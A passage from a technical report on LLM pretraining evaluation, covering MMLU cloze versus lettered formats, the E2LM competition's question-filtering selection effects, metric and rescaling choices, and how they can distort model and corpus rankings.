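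| MMLU-Pro, likelihood | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| EPFL_QA | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.35 |

SciKnowEval is an existing collection of science questions, and MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question. The top three totals are close together. Yagoubi and colleagues had given MMLU-Pro in its standard format a total of only 0.24, with a signal quality of 0.34. For both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, changing the format mattered far more than any later choice of metric or questions.

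The team built EPFL_QA from quizzes and exams at EPFL, a Swiss university. It did badly, probably because exam papers often define symbols and context once for several questions, so an extracted question may make no sense alone. The mixture of simple recall questions and hard calculations may also have hurt. Accuracy levelled off early, as if the models quickly learned the easy questions and never managed the others.

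The team's likelihood metric is the same as bits per byte except for its sign and units. Bits per byte had raised MMLU's signal-to-noise ratio in experiments by Heineman and colleagues, but on MMLU-Pro the team's metric did worse than accuracy in both heavily weighted components. Scientific content fell from 0.54 with accuracy to 0.37 with likelihood, which makes sense if the web-only model also learned to predict how answers are worded, since the metric ignores the wrong options. The team similarly concludes that surface features of the text can distort likelihoods. That doesn't obviously explain why signal quality fell from 0.93 to 0.82, because a likelihood registers every small improvement and should give a smooth curve. Perhaps shifts in general style from one checkpoint to the next moved the likelihoods of thousands of answers together. Averaging over questions would not remove such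 shifts.

### Questions chosen for their learning curves

Morai's large improvement came from discarding questions. For each one, the team calculated how much the probability of the correct answer had risen between the first and last checkpoints, averaged over the six models:

gain = (1/6) × Σ [ P(correct at last checkpoint) − P(correct at first checkpoint) ]

They kept the half with the largest gains, and the total rose from 0.72 to 0.801. The scientific content score rose from 0.4 to 0.6. With a weight of 0.4, that accounts for 0.08 of the 0.081 increase. The filter barely changed the rest of the score, where signal quality was presumably already high.

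Morai interprets a gain near zero as a sign that a question is too easy or too hard, but a long answer can also produce one. Long answers have tiny probabilities, and if a probability climbs from one in a billion to one in a million, the gain still rounds to zero. The team noticed that the filter tended to remove questions with long answers, and plans to correct for length. One way would be to use the change in log-probability.

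Noor applied two filters. The first kept all questions from subjects such as mathematics and physics, and kept questions from other scientific subjects only if a language model with 7 billion parameters accepted them five times out of five. The second fitted a straight line to each remaining question's margin across the checkpoints and kept only the questions whose line sloped upwards.

Both teams' filters choose questions because they improved on certain checkpoints, so those questions will show improvement on those checkpoints whether or not the models learned anything. Suppose a model guesses afresh at its first and last checkpoints, with a 25 percent chance of being right each time. It goes from wrong to right on 18.75 percent of the questions, from right to wrong on another 18.75 percent, and shows no change on the other 62.5 percent. Keeping the half with the largest gains retains every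 question that went from wrong to right and none that went from right to wrong. On the questions kept, accuracy rises from 6 percent to 44 percent.

Morai averaged the gains of its six models. If all six were guessing independently, averaging would weaken the effect but not remove it. Each model's accuracy on the selected questions would still rise from about 15 to 35 percent, but it would be 25 percent at any checkpoint not used to select them.

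Keeping only the questions whose margins slope upward can produce an even more convincing curve. Suppose that every question's margin is noise around a constant value, independent from one checkpoint to the next. About half of MMLU's 14,042 questions will slope upward by luck. Each of these still looks erratic on its own, but their average rises along a nearly straight line, because they were chosen for being lower early and higher late. With 20 checkpoints, the average's monotonicity would be about 0.99.

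Real models do learn, so not all of the improvement in the selected questions is an artefact. Shaikespear's experiments roughly indicate what filtering achieves without learning curves. The team removed questions that failed an automatic check of text quality, and MMLU's total went from 0.731 to 0.729 with the default settings and 0.710 with strict ones. It also merged MMLU, MMLU-Pro and EPFL_QA and kept the questions whose answers were most probable under a science model relative to a general-purpose model, which scored 0.72. Only the filter based on learning curves had a published gain, as one would expect if the selection effect accounted for much of the improvement. But learning curves also contain information about which questions suit small models, and these results cannot separate the two explanations.

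### How much the withheld checkpoints can show

The organisers withheld checkpoints to discourage tests tailored to the public ones. But signal quality, which makes up half of the total score, uses only checkpoints up to 200 billion tokens. Participants had these same checkpoints when choosing their questions, so withholding the others does not discourage tailoring for that half of the score.

Ranking consistency, which measures whether an early lead lasts, does use later checkpoints, but they come from the same runs. If a run's random start happened to favour certain questions, the run may go on favouring them, and a lead based on those questions would persist without being repeatable in another run.

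For scientific content, the withheld web-only model can even make matters worse. The model it was compared with was one of the six public models, so Morai's filter had selected questions on which that model improved, regardless of what the web-only model learned. Suppose two equally good datasets, A and B, each teach the answers to 300 questions out of 1,000, with no overlap, and models guess the rest. Models trained on either dataset score 47.5 percent. If a filter keeps the 500 questions on which models trained on A improved most, it keeps all 300 that A teaches but only about 86 of those that B teaches. Models trained on A then score 70 percent, and those trained on B score 38 percent. Using such a test to choose training data would steer a developer towards data resembling what the filter's models were trained on.

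Participants could also learn about the withheld models indirectly, because each valid submission returned a total score calculated with the hidden checkpoints. The rules allowed ten submissions a day, and teams made 136 valid ones, or about 11 per active team. That was enough to allow some selection of lucky results, but far less than filtering thousands of questions individually would allow.

Models that played no part in the selection would give a much better test. This could be done without further training by filtering the questions with the 0.5- and 1-billion-parameter models, then drawing the curves for the 3-billion-parameter ones. That would remove much of the effect of luck in individual runs, but it could not detect a bias toward the data mixture, because all six models were trained on the same one.

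An evaluator could use the DataDecide models, which cover 25 corpora, to test whether Morai's selected half of MMLU helps small models rank corpora correctly. The evaluator would score the small models on that half and on a random half of the same size, then count how many pairs of corpora each half ranks in the same order as the large models' scores on the full test. The large models should be scored on the full test because the selected questions might favour certain corpora at both model sizes. The same check would suit the 16 MMLU subjects that Heineman and colleagues selected by signal-to-noise ratio, but it would need other models because they used the DataDecide models to choose those subjects.

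## A comparison of scoring setups across model sizes

A developer who keeps every question still has to choose a format, a metric, a prompt and several other settings before a test produces a score, and these choices can reverse a result. Qian and colleagues give an example with six Norwegian models that differ only in their training corpus. They scored the models on the same multiple-choice tests in two ways, both with five solved examples and the best of several prompts:

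| | Setup A | Setup B |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Cloze | Lettered |
| Metric | Accuracy | Answer probability |
| Length normalisation | None | Per character |
| Rescaling | Against chance | By mean and spread (z-score) |
| Average | Over task categories | Over tests |

At the end of training, the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of −0.6. Six models form 15 pairs, and only three of those pairs were in the same order under both setups. The corpus MADLAD-400 came first under setup A and last under setup B, while two corpora of machine-translated text moved from the bottom to the top.

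Two random rankings of six models would disagree at least this much about 7 percent of the time, and Qian and colleagues presumably chose a striking case. But a developer who had used only one setup would not have known that the other gave a different winner. Setup B also scores the probability a model assigns to the correct answer's letter, so a model can gain just by expecting some letter after "Answer:". Setup B may therefore have favoured corpora with more quiz pages.

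### Three criteria for a good setup

The full study covers 26 models with 2 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. Qian and colleagues scored 11 checkpoints per model on 80 tasks and varied eight choices. Five are in the table. The other three were the number of solved examples (none or five), whether to use one or several prompts, and, for written answers, the method of choosing each token. For multiple-choice tests alone, the options combine into 1,488 setups. The comparison of formats uses only 24 Finnish and Norwegian tests. The only version of MMLU the paper mentions is French, and the French tests come in a single format, so the results apply to lettered MMLU only by analogy.

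The study judges setups by three criteria. One is monotonicity, the rank correlation between training progress and score. Another is non-randomness:

non-randomness = (best final score − chance level) / noise

The noise is the standard deviation of a model's last five scores, averaged over the models. If the best of six models finishes at 31 percent on a four-option test and the noise is 0.4 points, non-randomness is (31 − 25) / 0.4 = 15. If all six models were guessing, non-randomness would still be about 1.3 on average, because the highest of six random scores tends to be above chance. The maximum random baseline exceeds 25 percent for the same reason.

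Ranking consistency is the average Kendall's tau between the model rankings at consecutive checkpoints. For the small models, the average covers the second half of training. Ranking consistency is 1 if the order never changes. With six models, swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers tau from 1 to 0.87 for that pair of checkpoints. The E2LM competition used the same name for a different quantity, the share of later checkpoints at which an early leader was still ahead.

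Qian and colleagues judged each choice by comparing pairs of setups that differed only in that choice and calculating the percentage of pairs in which each option did better. An option's win rate is the average of its percentages over the three criteria. The win rate ignores the size of each win, so an option that is always slightly better gets 100 percent.

### Results for small and larger models

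For the 2-billion-parameter models, answer probability won 93 percent of its comparisons and accuracy won 6 percent. The cloze format won 76 percent and the lettered format 20 percent. Prompts with five solved examples beat prompts with none 70 percent of the time, mostly because the examples made the curves rise more steadily. Dividing log-likelihoods by the number of characters had a much smaller advantage, winning 55 percent of its comparisons.

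Qian and colleagues then repeated the analysis on checkpoints of three larger multilingual models, Olmo 3 7B, Apertus 8B and Prelude 9B. Accuracy's win rate rose to 37 percent and answer probability's fell to 63. The lettered format rose to 38 percent and the cloze format fell to 61. The separate criteria give a clearer picture of the change:

| Win rate (%) | Monotonicity | Non-randomness | Ranking consistency | Average |
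|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability, 2B | 92 | 95 | 92 | 93 |
| Answer probability, 7B to 9B | 44 | 93 | 52 | 63 |
| Lettered format, 2B | 2 | 25 | 33 | 20 |
| Lettered format, 7B to 9B | 30 | 13 | 71 | 38 |

(Three of the non-randomness figures, 93, 25 and 13, are calculations from the published averages.)

In the larger models, answer probability no longer has an advantage on monotonicity or ranking consistency, and its overall lead comes entirely from non-randomness. The lettered format ranks these models more consistently than the alternatives do, but its curves still rise less steadily.

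These models are larger than the small ones and trained on 60 to 150 times as many tokens (6 to 15 trillion). By the end of its run, Olmo 3 7B had used about 200 times the compute of a small model. If its ten checkpoints were evenly spaced, even the earliest would have used more compute than older models needed for their lettered MMLU scores to rise above chance. The study therefore compares models before and after that transition but does not follow any single model through it.

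The ranking figures for the larger models also rest on very little data: three models between 3 and 6 trillion tokens, and two models between 6 and 8 trillion, where tau can only be 1 or −1. Qian and colleagues call the differences between the two groups suggestive. Some choices worked well in both groups, including five solved examples, several prompts and division by characters. But a setup's overall score for small models only moderately predicted its score for larger ones, with correlations ranging from 0.30 in Norwegian to 0.66 in Finnish.

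### Why answer probability looks so far above chance

Answer probability normalized by character count is closely related to bits per byte, and for a single answer in plain English letters it equals 2^(−bits per byte). In three of the four languages, Qian and colleagues computed answer probability only with this normalization. They set its chance level at 0, which is far too low for any model that has learned to write.

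The photosynthesis question from the start of this report shows why. The model gave "carbon dioxide" a probability of 0.18, which becomes 0.89 after normalization by character count. The same calculation gives 0.74 for "oxygen", 0.68 for "nitrogen" and 0.65 for "hydrogen". If the answer key wrongly listed hydrogen as correct, the model would still score 0.65 on this question, well above 0. A fairer baseline would be the average for the wrong options, 0.69. The model beats that baseline by 0.20, less than a quarter of the 0.89 counted as non-randomness.

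Much of answer probability's success on this criterion may therefore reflect fluency. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) provides some direct evidence. The study reworded answer options and kept the wording to which each model assigned the highest probability. On English ARC-Easy questions, this raised the log-likelihood of correct answers by an average of 1.50 in a 1-billion-parameter model, which in natural logarithms makes the correct answer about 4.5 times as probable. Wrong answers gained more, 1.79, and accuracy fell by 1.9 points. Across three model sizes and two languages, the gains for right and wrong options usually differed by less than 0.3.

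Machine-translated training data could have a similar effect, because some of the Finnish tests are Finnish versions of English ones. A model trained on translated text could assign higher probability to the wording of a translated answer without having learned more facts. In the E2LM competition, a similar likelihood metric did worse than accuracy on MMLU-Pro.

The choice of baseline does not fully explain answer probability's advantage. It has no effect on monotonicity or ranking consistency, where answer probability also won 92 percent of comparisons for small models. But fluency and style could contribute to those results, since fluency also improves steadily during training and a corpus that suits the style of a test will probably keep its lead from one checkpoint to the next.

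### Rescaling scores against chance

A score of 40 percent on a four-option test is better, relative to guessing, than 55 percent on a two-option test. Before averaging different tests, evaluators therefore often rescale each score so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score becomes 1:

rescaled score = max( 0, (score − chance) / (1 − chance) )

Scores on tests with different numbers of options can be compared by rescaling them so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. A four-option score of 40 percent becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.20, and a two-option score of 55 percent becomes (0.55 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.10. A lettered MMLU score of 26.5 percent becomes 0.02.

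The max in the formula replaces negative results with 0, a step called clipping. Clipping biases the average upwards when models are near chance. Suppose a model guesses on four tests with four options each:

| Test | Score (%) | Rescaled | Rescaled and clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | −0.040 | 0 |
| 2 | 24 | −0.013 | 0 |
| 3 | 26 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 4 | 28 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Average | 25 | 0 | 0.013 |

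A model can be exactly at chance overall and still have a clipped average above 0. A model that scored 25 percent on every test would get 0 and appear worse, although the only difference is that its scores vary less. Clipping also hides real changes below the baseline. If a model stops answering A to everything and its MMLU score rises from 22.9 to 25 percent, the clipped score stays at 0.

Clipping a guesser's score at 0 raises its mean to 0.40 standard errors above 0 and shrinks its standard deviation from 1 to 0.58 standard errors. Averaging over more independent tests reduces the random variation but not this upward bias, which makes the bias easier to mistake for learning. With ten tests of equal length, the guesser's average is about two of its own standard deviations above the supposed chance level, even without selecting the best model.

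Qian and colleagues clip negative scores to 0 for each prompt before combining prompts, but their non-randomness formula still treats 0 as the chance level. This may contribute to baseline rescaling's 73 percent win rate on non-randomness. Keeping negative values in the average removes the mismatch, and readers can still recognise a value below 0 as worse than guessing.

The z-score avoids clipping but creates a worse problem near chance, where it amplifies noise. It subtracts a test's average over all models and checkpoints from each score, then divides by the standard deviation of those scores. Suppose the standard deviation is 8 points on a cloze test because the models are learning, and 0.5 points on a lettered test because the models are guessing. A 1-point gain from lucky guesses on the lettered test then changes the overall average as much as a real gain of 16 points on the cloze test.

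### Taking the best of several prompts

Each test in the study has up to six prompts that word the task differently. In 80 percent of 672 pairs of setups, using the highest score across prompts gave better non-randomness than using the mean. But the study compares the highest of several scores with the chance level for a single prompt, so part of this advantage comes from the comparison itself.

In an appendix, Qian and colleagues report that after only 2 billion tokens, the best prompt's accuracy was already 3.0 points above the average prompt's, compared with 5.3 points at the end of training. Luck could easily produce the early gap. If five people guess independently on a test with 300 four-option questions, the best of them can be expected to beat their average by 2.9 points. The prompts' scores are less independent, because the same model answers all of them.

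On full MMLU, the best of five random guessers would be expected to score only about 0.4 points above 25 percent, but that is still a large part of the movement in many near-chance curves. Averaging over prompts avoids the bias from picking the best one and also gave steadier curves in 58 percent of the pairs. A developer who prefers to report the best prompt's score should compare it with the maximum random baseline for that number of prompts.

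### Whether the chosen corpus was the right one

None of the three criteria measures whether a setup led to a good decision. For example, a metric that records only how much probability a model gives to grammatical continuations would rise throughout training, end far above an untrained model's value, and probably rank the corpora in the same order at most checkpoints. It could do well on all three criteria without testing any knowledge. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for which setup is best and that a high-scoring one might measure a narrow ability.

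A stronger test needs larger models trained on the same corpora, and Magnusson and colleagues had such models for 25 English corpora. The small models' answer probability predicted the large models' cloze accuracy well until the small models' compute approached that of the large ones. This makes the recommendation for small models more credible in the cloze format, but the finding does not extend to the probability of an answer letter.

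### Reporting the better of two formats

The OLMES standard handles the change in the best format by scoring every model both ways and reporting the higher result. This gives weak and strong models a meaningful score, but the scores may then measure different skills. Four of the models that Gu and colleagues tested on MMLU show the difficulty:

| Model | Lettered (%) | Cloze (%) | OLMES score (%) |
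|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 28.0 | 42.1 | 42.1 |
| OLMo-7B | 28.3 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 40.4 | 37.1 | 40.4 |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 54.4 | 42.4 | 54.4 |

OLMo-7B and StableLM2-1.6B appear tied, but OLMo-7B leads by 3.4 points in the cloze format and trails by 12.1 in the lettered format. Falcon-7B and OLMo-7B-0424 score nearly the same in the cloze format but differ by 12.3 points under OLMES.

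OLMo-7B-0424 is a later version of OLMo-7B. The blog post that announced it, which Gu and colleagues cite, has "A 24 point improvement on MMLU" in its title. In the table, the lettered score rises by 26.1 points between the versions and the cloze score by 1.9. The cloze format understates progress in strong models. Between Llama2-7B and Llama3-70B, for example, the lettered score rises about twice as much as the cloze score. Even at that rate, a cloze gain of 1.9 points would correspond to only about 4 lettered points, so most of the improvement probably came from the newer model learning to use the lettered format. This helps anyone who wants a model to answer lettered questions, but it is not evidence that the model learned many more facts from the new training recipe.

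The better format also depends on the test. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared the formats on 22 finished models with 0.6 to 24 billion parameters. Without solved examples, the models averaged 63.6 percent on lettered MMLU and 40.1 percent on cloze MMLU. On HellaSwag, where the task is to continue a passage, they averaged 34.4 percent with letters and 70.8 percent in the cloze format. The paper suggests that continuations resemble ordinary training text, while many exam questions only make sense with the options in view. Moving MMLU to the lettered format is therefore not a reason to move every other test.

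The number of solved examples in the prompt can also change which format scores higher. With no examples, Llama-3.2-1B scored 42.3 percent on lettered MMLU and 34.1 percent on the cloze version. With five, the lettered score dropped to 33.4 percent and the cloze score rose to 36.9 percent. Lee and colleagues drew their examples at random from a validation set instead of using MMLU's fixed five per subject, which may have made the lettered prompt harder to follow.

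They also fine-tuned a small classifier to choose the format separately for each question, and report large gains on HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande. These gains look like an artefact. The paper lists the index of the answer among the classifier's inputs. If a model answers every lettered question with A, a classifier that knows the right answer can send all the A questions to the lettered format, where the model is always right, and the rest to the cloze format. The expected score is s + (1 − s)c, where s is the lettered score and c the cloze score. For Llama-3.2-1B this comes close to the reported results:

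| Test | Lettered (%) | Cloze (%) | Expected (%) | Reported with classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25.1 | 62.7 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| PIQA | 49.1 | 76.7 | 88.1 | 88.4 |
| WinoGrande | 49.5 | 59.0 | 79.3 | 76.4 |

On MMLU, where most of these models can use answer letters, the classifier lowered the average score by 1.2 points. This problem does not affect the comparison of the two formats, because that comparison doesn't depend on the classifier.

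### Changing format during a run

Switching from cloze to lettered MMLU can change a model's score by 12 points without further training, upwards for OLMo-7B-0424 and downwards for Pythia-6.7B. A curve that joins cloze scores to later lettered scores could therefore show a sudden jump or drop where the model did not change.

No fixed number of training tokens is a safe point to switch to lettered scoring. The lettered score began to rise at about 400 billion tokens for OLMo-7B-0424, about 800 billion for the 13-billion-parameter model of Madaan and colleagues, and 180 billion for the wide 3-billion-parameter model in the E2LM competition. Parameter count is no better a guide, since StableLM2-1.6B could answer with letters and the larger Falcon-7B barely could.

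Developers have adopted several rules to deal with this. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on a model with about 0.65 billion parameters trained on 6.2 trillion tokens, uses the cloze format for early diagnostics and the lettered format for final results. In its early comparison of two training runs, the cloze curves were smooth and clearly separate, while the lettered curves stayed near 25 percent and often crossed. Its developers keep this division fixed and contrast it with reporting whichever format gives the better score on each test. This prevents them from choosing the more favourable format after seeing the results, but comparing an early cloze score with a final lettered score does not measure how much the model improved.

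*Olmo 3* avoids a switch within a run by using two sets of tests. Small experiments use bits per byte, and the final pretraining run uses the main set, which includes lettered MMLU. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) includes a multiple-choice test in its main results only if at least one of the 1-billion-parameter models scores five points above chance. Lettered MMLU did not meet this threshold, so the main results include MMLU only in bits per byte. For lettered MMLU the threshold is 30 percent, which is more than 13 standard errors above chance on the full test and well above the 26.9 percent from always answering D. But one model above the threshold is not enough for a fair comparison of all the models, because if only one has learned to use letters, the lettered ranking will mostly reflect that skill.

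Within a long run, it is safest to score both formats from the beginning and plot them as separate curves. Adding the lettered format to a cloze evaluation takes only about a quarter more passes through the model. The lettered curve becomes useful for comparing recipes once every model has stayed clearly above the score from always choosing the same letter over several checkpoints, with the same prompt throughout. Until then, a gap between two lettered scores may only mean that one model learned the format earlier.

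Plotting the higher of the two scores at each checkpoint, as OLMES would, avoids an artificial jump but can still make learning appear to speed up. The line follows the cloze score until the lettered score overtakes it, then follows the lettered score, which usually climbs faster. If the cloze score was gaining 1 point per 100 billion tokens before the crossing and the lettered score gains 2 afterwards, the line becomes twice as steep even if the model is acquiring knowledge at the same rate. Plotting the cloze score separately would show whether the rate of learning had changed.
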